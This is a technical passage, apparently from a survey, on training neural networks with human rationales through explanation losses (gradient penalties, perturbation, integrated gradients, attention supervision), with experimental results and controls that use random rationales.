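Heo and colleagues propose changing the masked features during training and requiring the network to keep predicting the correct label. Their loss adds a second cross-entropy term, computed at the worst input obtainable by changing each masked feature by at most *κ*. With *κ* = 1, this term penalises the two-unit network above, because removing the word changes its prediction.

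Finding the worst input exactly is too expensive, so they compare three approximations:

- Random perturbation adds noise to the masked features and averages the resulting losses.
- Adversarial perturbation searches for a damaging change in several gradient steps, and may miss the worst one.
- Interval bound propagation passes a whole range of values through the network, layer by layer, to obtain limits that the output cannot exceed.

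When *t* ranges from 0 to 1 in the two-unit network, the first unit outputs between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent, so it gives valid but loose bounds of −4 and 4 on the logit, whose true range is −2 to 2. Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers.

In a Gaussian process analysis, perturbation training limits how much an irrelevant feature can change the output. This limit falls as training covers more of the feature's possible values, so smoothing the function is no longer the only way to lower it.

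Coverage becomes difficult when many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues consider a linear regression in which *D* irrelevant features each equal the target exactly, while the one relevant feature equals the target plus noise of variance 1/*K*. After training with random perturbations of variance 1, the relevant feature has a weight of *K*/(*D* + *K*). With *K* = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature and 0.01 for a thousand, because the perturbations average out across the thousand copies. A gradient penalty avoids this problem in a linear model because it acts directly on the weight of each masked feature.

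The experiments used four image datasets. The first is a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image and swaps sides with the digit at random. The researchers made it because earlier work had found all methods equally good on an easier version. The second contains healthy and diseased plant leaves, with masks over the background. The third is the skin dataset. The fourth contains photographs of animals, and the researchers ran only four of the methods on it. For the other three datasets, the table gives each method's percentage accuracy on the group of test images it classified worst, averaged over three runs.

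| Training method | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random perturbation | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial perturbation and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

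The gradient penalty beat training on labels alone on all three of these datasets, and the two stronger forms of perturbation beat the gradient penalty by 1 to 10 points. The skin results are less certain because the gradient penalty's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across runs.

On the decoy digits, combining the gradient penalty with interval bounds nearly doubled the accuracy of either method alone. The gradient sizes may explain this. With the gradient penalty, the median gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had apparently made the network less sensitive to both. With interval bounds, the gradient on the decoy was much larger, at 6.7, but only about a twentieth of the gradient on the digit. A small gradient in the masked region is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped relying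 on that region, unless the gradient elsewhere is much larger.

Perturbation did not remove all reliance on the patch in the skin images either. Painting over the patches in non-cancerous images reduced accuracy on those images from 99.0% to 62.2% for models trained adversarially, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for models trained with interval bounds. These figures varied by about 17 points between runs, and some of the drop may be a reaction to the editing.

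Perturbation can also take longer than the gradient penalty. On the skin images, the gradient penalty and interval bounds each took a little over twice as long as training on labels alone. Adversarial perturbation took 4.9 times as long, or 7 times when combined with the gradient penalty.

### Penalising the gradient across a region

Two of the same researchers returned to the gradient penalty two years later in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025). The paper penalises the largest masked gradient within a distance *ε* of the training input, where only masked features may move. In the two-unit network, the slope of 8 at *t* = 0.5 is within half a unit of every real text, so this penalty would be large where the original is zero.

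If the masked gradient is at most *δ* throughout the region, the integral given earlier limits the change in output to *δε*. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser limit, *δε*(1 + *ε*/2), by claiming that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivative. This claim is false in general, since a small slope can change rapidly, but the simpler limit holds without it.

The method approximates the largest gradient within a region by random sampling, adversarial search or interval bounds. The formulas for these approximations measure how much the gradient changes within the region, whereas the stated objective concerns its size. A linear classifier that relied entirely on a masked feature would have a constant gradient, so these formulas would give it no penalty. The theory therefore does not fully describe the method as presented.

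The interval version nevertheless did well. On a Decoy MNIST test, its accuracy on the worst group was 94.7%, compared with 85.4% for the original gradient penalty and 88.1% for the 2023 combination of interval bounds and gradient penalty. On the plant images, the figures were 82.3%, 64.8% and 76.0%, in the same order. On the skin images, the interval version scored 71.5%, barely ahead of the 2023 combination at 70.9%, but the random-sampling version reached 78.2%. In a test with varying numbers of masks, the interval version needed no weight decay, as expected if the original penalty depends on smoothing to control the model's behaviour between training points.

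Neither this method nor input perturbation deals with proxies, because both change only the masked features.

### When a rationale reduces the number of examples needed

The VC dimension of a set of classifiers measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. Sets with a higher VC dimension generally need more training examples. Linear classifiers on 1,000 features have a VC dimension of 1,001. If masks completely rule out the same 990 features in every example, this falls to 11. Ruling out one spurious feature lowers it only to 1,000. That barely reduces the number of examples needed, but it may determine which rule the network learns. If a spurious feature matches the label in every training example, more examples of the same kind will never reveal that it is spurious, whereas a mask that rules it out supplies that information.

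*PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) studies the question for graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. In its clearest example, every graph consists of two separate rings. The small ring has three or four points, and that number determines the label. The large ring can have any number of points above five. If the learner may choose any classifier, the VC dimension is infinite, because there are infinitely many large rings to memorise. When rationales mark the small ring, there are only two different rationales, and the corresponding dimension is 2. In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the number of different rationales that the classifiers can label in every possible way.

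This result assumes a stronger use of rationales than a gradient penalty makes. The learner checks whether a new graph contains the rationale of any training example and, if so, copies that example's label. The result also assumes that the rationale almost completely determines the label.

Zheng and colleagues also show how perturbation can increase the number of examples needed. Suppose a classifier can only count edges, and graphs in one class have *n* edges while those in the other have *n* + 1. One labelled example from each class is enough to tell them apart. If the training set also contains copies with edges added or removed, the counts overlap and the classifier can no longer separate the classes reliably. In an experiment on artificial graphs with four training examples, realistic alterations raised one network's accuracy from about 75% to over 90%. On a dataset of molecules, another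 network performed worse with unrealistic alterations than without them. Image perturbations carry a similar risk when they produce backgrounds that no camera would record. A gradient penalty avoids this risk because it creates no altered inputs, but it gives no direct information about what happens far from the training data.

The penalty's effect also depends on which pixels are masked. On the colour images from 2017, masking only the corners slowed learning at first, but masking only the three top-row pixels, or everything except them, improved accuracy for a given number of examples.

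Even when the mask leaves only the relevant region, the penalty may not reduce the amount of training data needed. Tao and Shokri trained networks to tell whether a triangle points up or down, with a rectangle marking the relevant part, and tested them on pentagons cut from the triangles, which follow the same rule. With 50 training images, networks trained on labels alone averaged 71.3% accuracy, and those trained with the gradient penalty averaged 59.6%. In a second task with 500 drawings of foxes and cats, the gradient penalty did slightly better than labels alone, with 79.5% against 76.4%.

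Their own method did better in both cases, scoring 83.3% and 89.0%. It alternates between ordinary training and adjusting an extra layer so that the network's internal features for the whole image resemble those for the marked region alone. They suggest that the gradient penalty performs poorly because the cross-entropy and the explanation loss can push the weights in opposite directions. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method and uses simple drawings, but it is a clear case in which correct masks did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed.

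## Other explanation methods and loss functions used in place of the input gradient

An explanation loss combines an attribution method with a measure of how far its scores are from the human rationale. Hartmann and Sonntag write the general form as

*L* = Σᵢ dist(*h*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

where *a*ᵢ is the attribution of input part *i* and *h*ᵢ is the value that the person wants it to have. Ross and colleagues chose the input gradient as the attribution, zero as the target for every masked feature, and the squared difference as the distance. Between 2019 and 2022, other researchers replaced each of these parts. They mainly wanted to deal with saturation, to avoid differentiating twice, or to score larger units than single pixels.

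### Attributions along a path

The smallest change is to multiply the gradient by the input:

*a*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

Input times gradient multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. In a linear model, this equals *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, the amount that the feature adds to the score, whereas the plain gradient is *w*ᵢ whatever the feature's value. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses input times gradient to train text classifiers because it needs only one backward pass. The method doesn't fix saturation, since a zero gradient stays zero after the multiplication.

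Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from an uninformative reference input *x*′ to the actual input:

*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

In the earlier film review example, the score was min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), and both gradients were zero when a review contained both "enchanting" and the studio's name. If the reference is a review with neither word, the slope on each word is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each word therefore gets an attribution of 0.5, and a mask on the studio's name now produces a penalty. The attributions always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In the two-unit network from the previous section, the masked word gets an attribution of 4, the full change it causes, although its gradient is zero on every real text. An attribution of zero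 still doesn't guarantee that the network is insensitive to a word, because positive and negative slopes can cancel along the path.

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, applied this method to a classifier of toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Trained on labels alone, the network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. They then set the target attribution to 0 for each term in a list of identity terms and left all other words unconstrained. With these targets, the two probabilities became 0.141 and 0.144, and accuracy on ordinary test comments rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. On artificial sentences that differed only in the identity term, AUC rose from 0.885 to 0.952.

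Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder also worked fairly well on the artificial sentences, with an AUC of 0.930, but it lowered accuracy on the ordinary comments to 93.9%. The penalty leaves the words in place, so the network can still use them, though doing so increases the loss. Liu and Avci acknowledge that the penalised classifier gives little weight to an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult.

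The integral makes training slow because approximating it means adding up gradients at several points on the path. With 50 points, training took 30 minutes instead of 1, and with 10 points it took 6 minutes.

Integrated gradients also depends on the reference. Image researchers often choose a black image, which makes *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ zero for every black pixel, so black pixels never receive any attribution. Dark pixels receive less attribution than bright ones for the same sensitivity. In Decoy MNIST, the square has a brightness of 255 for a 0 and 30 for a 9. If the network is equally sensitive to both squares, the squared penalty is about 72 times smaller for the 9.

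Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing a single reference by averaging over the training data. Their method, expected gradients, is

*a*ᵢ = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ]

where *x*′ is a random training example and *α* is a random number between 0 and 1. One draw per example gives a poor estimate of the average, but the errors even out over many training steps. The method therefore needs only one additional gradient calculation per step.

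Erion and colleagues mostly used it without any human rationale for individual examples. For images, they penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels:

Σᵢⱼ |*a*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − *a*ᵢ,ⱼ| + |*a*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ,ⱼ|

This penalty encodes a belief about how attributions should relate to each other and needs no target for any pixel. On a dataset of small photographs, it more than doubled accuracy under heavy random noise but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not give this robustness.

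### Splitting up the forward pass

Contextual decomposition obtains attributions without computing a gradient. For a chosen group of input features, it divides the output of every layer into a part *β* that comes from the group and a part *γ* that covers everything else. At the last layer, the logits are

*g*(*x*) = *β*(*x*) + *γ*(*x*)

and *β*(*x*) is the group's attribution. Dividing a weighted sum is easy, since each term belongs to one part or the other. A nonlinear unit needs a rule. One rule for a ReLU unit assigns ReLU(*β*) to the group and the remainder, ReLU(*β* + *γ*) − ReLU(*β*), to everything else.

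Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, built an explanation loss on these scores. They use a softmax to scale the scores to between 0 and 1, then penalise their absolute difference from a target. Because the scores come from the forward pass, training needs only first derivatives.

Contextual decomposition can also score several pixels as a unit, which matters when a spurious feature occupies the same pixels as the legitimate one. Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels. Test accuracy rose to 31.0%, compared with 0.2% for both ordinary training and the gradient penalty. Expected gradients reached 10.0%, the level of guessing. On Decoy MNIST, where the spurious feature has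 its own region, decomposition scored 97.2%, slightly below the gradient penalty's 99.0%.

Their main experiment used the skin images from the previous section, of which 19,372 were non-cancerous and 2,282 were cancerous. Coloured patches appear only in the non-cancerous images. The researchers started from a network already trained to classify photographs and trained only its last layers. The results are averages over three runs. F1 combines the share of cancers the network detects with the share of its cancer diagnoses that are correct.

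| Training method | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Labels only, training images with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Decomposition did best. On images without patches, leaving the patch images out of training gave half of decomposition's gain in AUC and three fifths of its gain in F1, but it did not raise AUC when images with patches were included. The gradient penalty's poor result may be partly due to its settings. It needed so much memory that the researchers had to use small batches and a low learning rate and could not search widely for better values. Heo and colleagues later found that the gradient penalty improved accuracy on the worst group of images in this dataset.

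A program, rather than a person, made the masks by dividing each image into regions and selecting those whose colour differed from typical Caucasian skin. This found patches but missed rulers and similar measures, which were also a spurious feature. In a rough count, these appeared in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the others, probably because doctors add one when they suspect cancer. The networks learned to use the rulers with or without the penalty.

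When Rieger and colleagues trained a full network on Decoy MNIST, one pass through the training data took 4.7 seconds with labels only, 11.2 with the gradient penalty, 17.1 with their decomposition method and 17.8 with expected gradients. Decomposition used the most memory. For a network trained in full, these measurements do not support their claim that decomposition is often much faster than gradient-based methods and uses less memory. They report a clear advantage only when the early layers stay fixed, as in the skin experiment. Erion and colleagues attribute the reported speed advantage over expected gradients to errors in how Rieger and colleagues implemented expected gradients, and claim that expected gradients is often faster. Expected gradients also has the practical advantage of working with any network that has gradients, while decomposition needs a rule for each kind of layer.

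### Gradients at a deeper layer

A convolutional network scans an image with many small pattern detectors. Each detector *k* produces a map *F*ᵏ of how strongly its pattern appears at each position, and later layers combine these maps to detect larger patterns. Grad-CAM computes attributions at the last convolutional layer, where the maps represent fairly complex patterns but still keep their rough positions. For a class score *s* and maps with *Z* positions, it calculates

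*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*s*/∂*F*ᵏᵢⱼ

*a*ᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ *w*ₖ*F*ᵏᵢⱼ)

The weight *w*ₖ is the average effect of detector *k* on the score, and the result is a coarse map of the image regions that supported the class. The backward pass can stop at that layer, before it reaches the pixels.

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) apply the penalty of Ross and colleagues at the last convolutional layer. They differentiate the summed log probabilities with respect to that layer instead of the pixels, and use Grad-CAM maps to inspect the result.

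The researchers tested it on 2,410 images of sugar beet leaf discs, 1,906 of them from plants they had infected with a fungus. One network used ordinary colour images, and another used hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of wavelengths, some invisible to people. Trained on labels alone, the networks respectively reached 89% and 99% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves.

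The second figure was suspiciously high, because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the hyperspectral network recognised infected samples mainly by the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf, even when the leaf had clear symptoms. Measurements confirmed that the agar reflected light differently under infected leaves.

A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the masks covered everything except the leaf. After retraining, the hyperspectral network's maps covered only the leaf and often picked out the disease spots. Its accuracy on the original test images fell from 99% to 95%. As an independent test, the researchers replaced the background in the test images with a uniform colour. With the average background colour, accuracy was 87% for the penalised network and 81% for the original one. With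 the average colour of whole images, accuracy was 82% for the penalised network and 50%, the same as guessing, for the original one.

This test is better evidence than the maps, because the researchers also used the maps to choose the penalty strength. The drop from 95% to between 82% and 87% may come from some remaining use of the background or from a reaction to the artificial colour. Each position in a deep layer also responds to a fairly large area of the image, so a position over the edge of the leaf can still carry information about the agar beside it.

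The correction failed on ordinary colour images. The researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1000, but the network never fully ignored the background. They suggest that the most useful differences between healthy and diseased tissue lie at wavelengths these images do not record.

### Attention weights

Many language models contain attention layers, which combine information from different tokens in a weighted average. If *s*ₜ measures how relevant the layer considers token *t*, its weight is

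*a*ₜ = exp(*s*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1. The forward pass already computes them, so using them as attributions takes almost no extra computation. Joshi and colleagues take them from the last layer.

However, an attention weight does not depend on which class is being explained, and later parts of the network may ignore what the attention layer passes on. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) compared attention weights with gradients in a network that answers questions about images. They hid image regions and recorded how much the score of the network's answer changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.10 for attention weights and 0.48 for gradients.

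The table compares the methods as explanation losses. Extra passes exclude the final backward pass that updates the weights.

| Attribution method | Output explained | Extra passes per training step | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Summed log probabilities | One backward | Yes |
| Input times gradient | Logit | One backward | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Class probability | 10 to 50 forward and backward | Yes |
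| Expected gradients | Any differentiable output | One forward and backward | Yes |
| Contextual decomposition | Logits | None, but a longer forward pass | No |
| Gradient at last convolutional layer | Summed log probabilities | One backward, as far as that layer | Only for later layers |
| Attention weights | No particular output | None | No |

### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose a classifier's input is "a dull and lifeless sequel", and the annotator marks "dull" and "lifeless" as the reasons for a negative label. The human rationale is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The classifier's attributions might be (0.05, 0.40, 0.05, 0.20, 0.30), with too much weight on "sequel". The table compares them with a more even set, (0.10, 0.30, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20). Both sets add up to 1, and the marked words total 0.60 in each.

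| Measure | Formula | Uneven attributions | More even attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (1/*n*) Σ(*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² | 0.219 | 0.208 |
| Absolute error | (1/*n*) Σ\|*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ\| | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| KL divergence | Σ*p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ) | 0.570 | 0.511 |
| Order loss | Σ over marked words of min(*a*ᵢ/*m* − 1, 0)² | 0.111 | 0 |

Squared error penalises large differences most heavily, so it is lower when neither marked word's attribution is far below its target. Absolute error is the same for both sets of attributions because, when attributions add up to 1, it depends only on the total given to the marked words, not on how that total is divided between them.

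KL divergence compares two probability distributions, so the human marks must first be divided by their total, which gives *p* = (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The divergence rises steeply if a marked word's attribution approaches zero. Unmarked words have *p*ᵢ = 0 and contribute nothing directly, but any attribution they receive leaves less for the marked words. Joshi and colleagues insert the zeros and ones without this normalisation, so for ordinary highlights their KL formula gives exactly the same value as their cross-entropy formula.

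In the order loss, *m* is the largest attribution of any unmarked word. The loss requires only that every marked word score at least *m*. In the uneven set, *m* is 0.30, the score for "sequel", so "dull" passes at 0.40, but "lifeless" at 0.20 is a third too low. In the more even set, both marked words pass, so the loss is zero even though "sequel" still receives a fifth of the attribution. Joshi and colleagues recommend this loss for noisy rationales.

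The scale of the attributions also matters. Attention weights for two marked words cannot both be 1, so squared error cannot fall below 0.1 in this example. Gradients have no upper limit and may be negative, so a target of 1 is arbitrary and a logarithm cannot be used without some conversion. Selvaraju and colleagues chose a ranking loss for this reason. It adds up the differences in attribution between each pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order to people. Applied to the five words, it would give 0.10 for the uneven set and 0 for the more even one.

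### Ruling out wrong reasons or requiring right ones

A target of zero for masked features rules out wrong reasons, while a positive target or a ranking requires the network to use the right ones. Squared error against a complete highlight does both, but not equally. For the uneven attributions above, the squared differences add up to 1.095, of which the three unmarked words contribute only 0.095. The loss therefore pushes the network much harder to rely more on "dull" and "lifeless" than to stop relying on "sequel".

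A person may know what is irrelevant without knowing what is relevant. The plant biologist could rule out the agar, but even an expert cannot say what a correct explanation should look like for an infected leaf without visible symptoms. Schramowski and colleagues therefore prefer to penalise wrong reasons in scientific work of this kind.

In other tasks people can readily point to the evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues used maps from an earlier study in which people saw a blurred image and sharpened parts of it until they could answer a question. The network divides an image into regions, each described by a list of numbers *P*ʳ. The attribution of region *r* is

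*a*ʳ = Σᵢ ∂*s*/∂*P*ʳᵢ

where *s* is the score of the correct answer. The ranking loss compares these attributions with the human maps, which covered about 6% of the dataset.

In their test, the common answers in the training data differ from those in the test data. The most frequent sport might be tennis in training and volleyball in testing, so a network that guesses from the question alone does badly. The ranking loss raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%, while applying the same loss to attention weights gave 39.4%. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, which rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. Accuracy on counting questions fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.6%. The comparison did not include maps of randomly chosen regions, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the maps being right.

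Liu and Avci also tried positive targets, setting the target attribution for known toxic words to 1. This helped considerably when they trained on only 1% or 5% of the comments, but the gain shrank once there was enough data for the network to learn the words by itself. With little data, a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than either network.

Requiring a network to rely on a feature can also reduce disparities between groups. Rieger and colleagues trained a network to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly classified 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high-risk. Hiding race from the network changed these figures only to 44% and 23%, since other features differ between the groups. Requiring more reliance on race and its interactions with other features lowered them to 39% and 20%,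 with no loss of accuracy. The network could then account for differences between the groups, such as their age distributions.

### Correcting explanations during training

All of these losses can use rationales that people provide before training. In explanatory interactive learning, a person sees the network's explanations and corrects them as training proceeds. An early system that Teso and colleagues describe, EluciDebug, sorted email with a simple word-based classifier. It showed users which words it relied on, and they could change the weights directly. A deep network has no single weight for a word or an image region, so it needs to learn from the correction. Schramowski and colleagues use the following procedure:

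1. Train the network on the examples labelled so far.
2. Select an unlabelled example, usually one that should be informative.
3. Show the person the predicted label and an explanation of it.
4. Obtain the correct label and, if necessary, a correction of the explanation.
5. Add the example and the correction to the training data, and repeat until the network is good enough or the budget runs out.

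The person supplies only the right label when the prediction is wrong, and corrects nothing when the prediction and explanation are both correct. The method is mainly for correct predictions with wrong explanations, where the person marks the parts that the network should not have used. This takes less work than giving a full rationale, because the person responds only to what the explanation shows. But a spurious feature missing from the explanation will go uncorrected, so the method depends on faithful attributions even before the penalty is applied.

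The program can turn the correction into a mask for the gradient penalty. Alternatively, it can create counterexamples by copying the input, changing the marked part at random, and keeping the label. Counterexamples also work for models that have no gradients. Schramowski and colleagues compared the two methods on images of clothing with decoy squares like those in Decoy MNIST. Accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training image, and 85% with either three counterexamples per image or the gradient penalty. A program simulated the user and marked every decoy correctly. The sugar beet experiment also simulated the interaction, applying the biologist's one judgement about the background to every image.

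A person can often make one such judgement for a whole task. Joshi and colleagues call this a task-level rationale, as opposed to an instance-level rationale for a single example. The list of identity terms used by Liu and Avci is another task-level rationale. Writing the list takes far less time than marking thousands of comments, but the list cannot distinguish a neutral mention of a group from an insult.

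Schramowski and colleagues tested whether users notice wrong explanations by showing 106 people a simulated classifier that gradually became perfectly accurate. Those who saw its explanations settle on a wrong rule trusted it less than those who saw the right rule, even though the predictions were identical. But the images had only nine black or white pixels, and the researchers had told participants the correct rule. In the sugar beet task, by contrast, finding the problem took an expert, a set of Grad-CAM maps and measurements of the agar.

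## What controlled experiments show about the value of human rationales

Most of the gains described so far are relative to a network trained on labels alone. An explanation loss adds a person's knowledge to training, but it also makes the training labels harder to fit, which can itself improve accuracy on new data, as weight decay does. Separating the two effects requires a control network trained with the same loss but a meaningless rationale, such as randomly chosen words.

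### Gains reported in 2021 and 2022

Joshi and colleagues tested whether human highlights help text classifiers on data from new sources. They used BigBird, a language model related to BERT. They trained some classifiers to judge short snippets from film reviews, then tested them on reviews of products and restaurants and on full-length film reviews. They trained others on natural language inference, using the dataset of Camburu and colleagues, and tested them on sentence pairs from a different dataset.

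The researchers combined three attribution methods with six measures of disagreement. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three runs. Scores are percentage accuracy for reviews and percentage F1 for inference.

| Training method | Film snippets (source of training data) | Products | Restaurants | Full film reviews | Inference, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
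| Input times gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Input times gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 55.3 |
| Attention weights, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 50.3 |

Accuracy on the original source hardly changed, so a test on held-out snippets would not have shown the gains elsewhere. The best loss depended on the task. The order loss gave the highest score on the new inference data, but on full film reviews it did worse than training on labels alone.

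The researchers also used contrast sets, in which people edit a review so that its label changes. Models trained on labels alone classified both the original and the edited version correctly for 73.9% of reviews, compared with 81.5% for models trained with an explanation penalty that used input times gradient and absolute error. On the contrast set for natural language inference, the same method made almost no difference (16.8% and 17.5%).

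These figures are uncertain because they come from only three runs. On full film reviews, the standard deviation when training on labels alone was 6.8 points, more than the gain from either absolute-error method. The 18 combinations and four unseen datasets also allow 72 comparisons with labels alone, and three or four of these would be expected to pass the 5% significance threshold by chance.

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021), Stacey, Belinkov and Rei found smaller gains but averaged them over 25 runs. They trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs. The last layer of BERT has 12 attention heads, each with its own attention weights. The loss was the squared error between these weights and a target that divides all the attention equally among the marked words. Applying the loss to three heads worked better than applying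 it to all 12.

They also converted free-text rationales into highlights by marking the rationale's words that also appear in the two sentences. In one pair, the premise describes a dog that swims towards the camera, and the hypothesis describes a dog sleeping in his bed. The annotator wrote that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, so the marked words are "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". This loses the point that the two activities exclude each other, but it works about as well as ordinary highlights. On validation data, free text raised accuracy by 0.46 points, highlights by 0.52 and the two combined by 0.57.

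The combination raised accuracy from 89.8% to 90.2% on test pairs from the same source. It also raised accuracy from 79.4% to 80.2% on the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, and by 0.8 and 0.9 points on two test sets from a different dataset. It did not improve accuracy on a set of pairs that people had written to fool existing models. DeBERTa, a more accurate successor to BERT, gained only 0.1 points on the original test set.

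Stacey and colleagues ran a control in which they shuffled the target attention among the words of each sentence. Accuracy fell to 89.5%, below the result for labels alone, and it also fell on the new dataset. They shuffled the premise and the hypothesis separately, so the total attention assigned to each sentence stayed the same. The human targets had shifted attention towards the premise, which received 51% of it when the loss covered all 12 heads, compared with 23% before. That shift alone might stop a network from guessing the label from the hypothesis, but the result with shuffled targets suggests that the shift is not enough and that the choice of words matters too. However, the researchers had selected the three heads by how much the real rationales helped them, which may have put the shuffled targets at a disadvantage.

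### Irrelevant regions in visual question answering

Selvaraju and colleagues' ranking loss raised accuracy by about seven points on questions whose common answers differ between training and test data, but their experiment had no control. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) added a control in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They tested the ranking loss and self-critical reasoning, a related method that also penalises the network when the region most important for the correct answer contributes even more to a wrong one.

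For the irrelevant target, they subtracted each human importance score from 1, so that the least relevant regions became the most important. They also tried random scores, either fixed or redrawn for each pass through the data. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Target for the attributions | Ranking loss, training | Ranking loss, test | Self-critical, training | Self-critical, test |
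|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

All the targets raised test accuracy by eight or nine points, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Networks trained with human targets and those trained with meaningless targets also tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on about 90% of the test set.

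Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the drop in training accuracy. Weakening the association between a question and its usual training answer helps when the test answers differ. On a dataset where the common answers are the same in training and testing, every version lowered accuracy, from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%.

They tested the explanation with a loss that uses no attributions at all. It adds a second target of zero for every possible answer, right or wrong:

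*L* = BCE(*p*, *a*) + *λ* BCE(*p*, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no question. *p* contains the predicted scores and *a* the correct ones. With *λ* = 1, the loss for a correct answer is −log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.5, so it penalises the network for being confident even when it is right. Using the extra term on only 1% of the training examples gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, about the same as with human maps.

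Human maps had some effect on the attributions. For correct answers, the region with the highest attribution was among the three most relevant regions 30% of the time with the ranking loss and 20% with self-critical reasoning. Both rates were higher than with irrelevant or random targets, but most correct answers still relied mainly on a region outside those three.

The test conditions may have hidden part of the benefit. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these networks receive descriptions of image regions, which often differ from what the image contains. A human map cannot direct a network to an object missing from its input. They report that the methods can be much more effective once the evaluation accounts for this. Even so, the gains published before 2020 did not depend on where people had looked.

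### Random words in text classification

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, applied the same kind of control to text. They trained BERT and DeBERTa with five explanation losses on the attention weights, using film reviews, film snippets, hate speech and comments for or against a topic. The control replaces the annotator's words with the same number of random words from the text, avoiding the annotator's choices where possible. A further control spreads attention evenly over all the words.

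Random words often helped as much as human highlights. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three runs, for BERT trained on the film reviews of Zaidan and colleagues. The explanation loss is KL divergence, except in the even-spread control.

| Target for the attention weights | 500 reviews, film test set | 500 reviews, Yelp test set | 1,472 reviews, film test set | 1,472 reviews, Yelp test set |
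|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Even spread | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Random words | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Human highlights | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

With 500 reviews, the results of training on labels alone varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16 on the film test set. Part of the gain from rationales may therefore come from improving runs in which ordinary training went badly. With all 1,472 reviews, there was little room for improvement.

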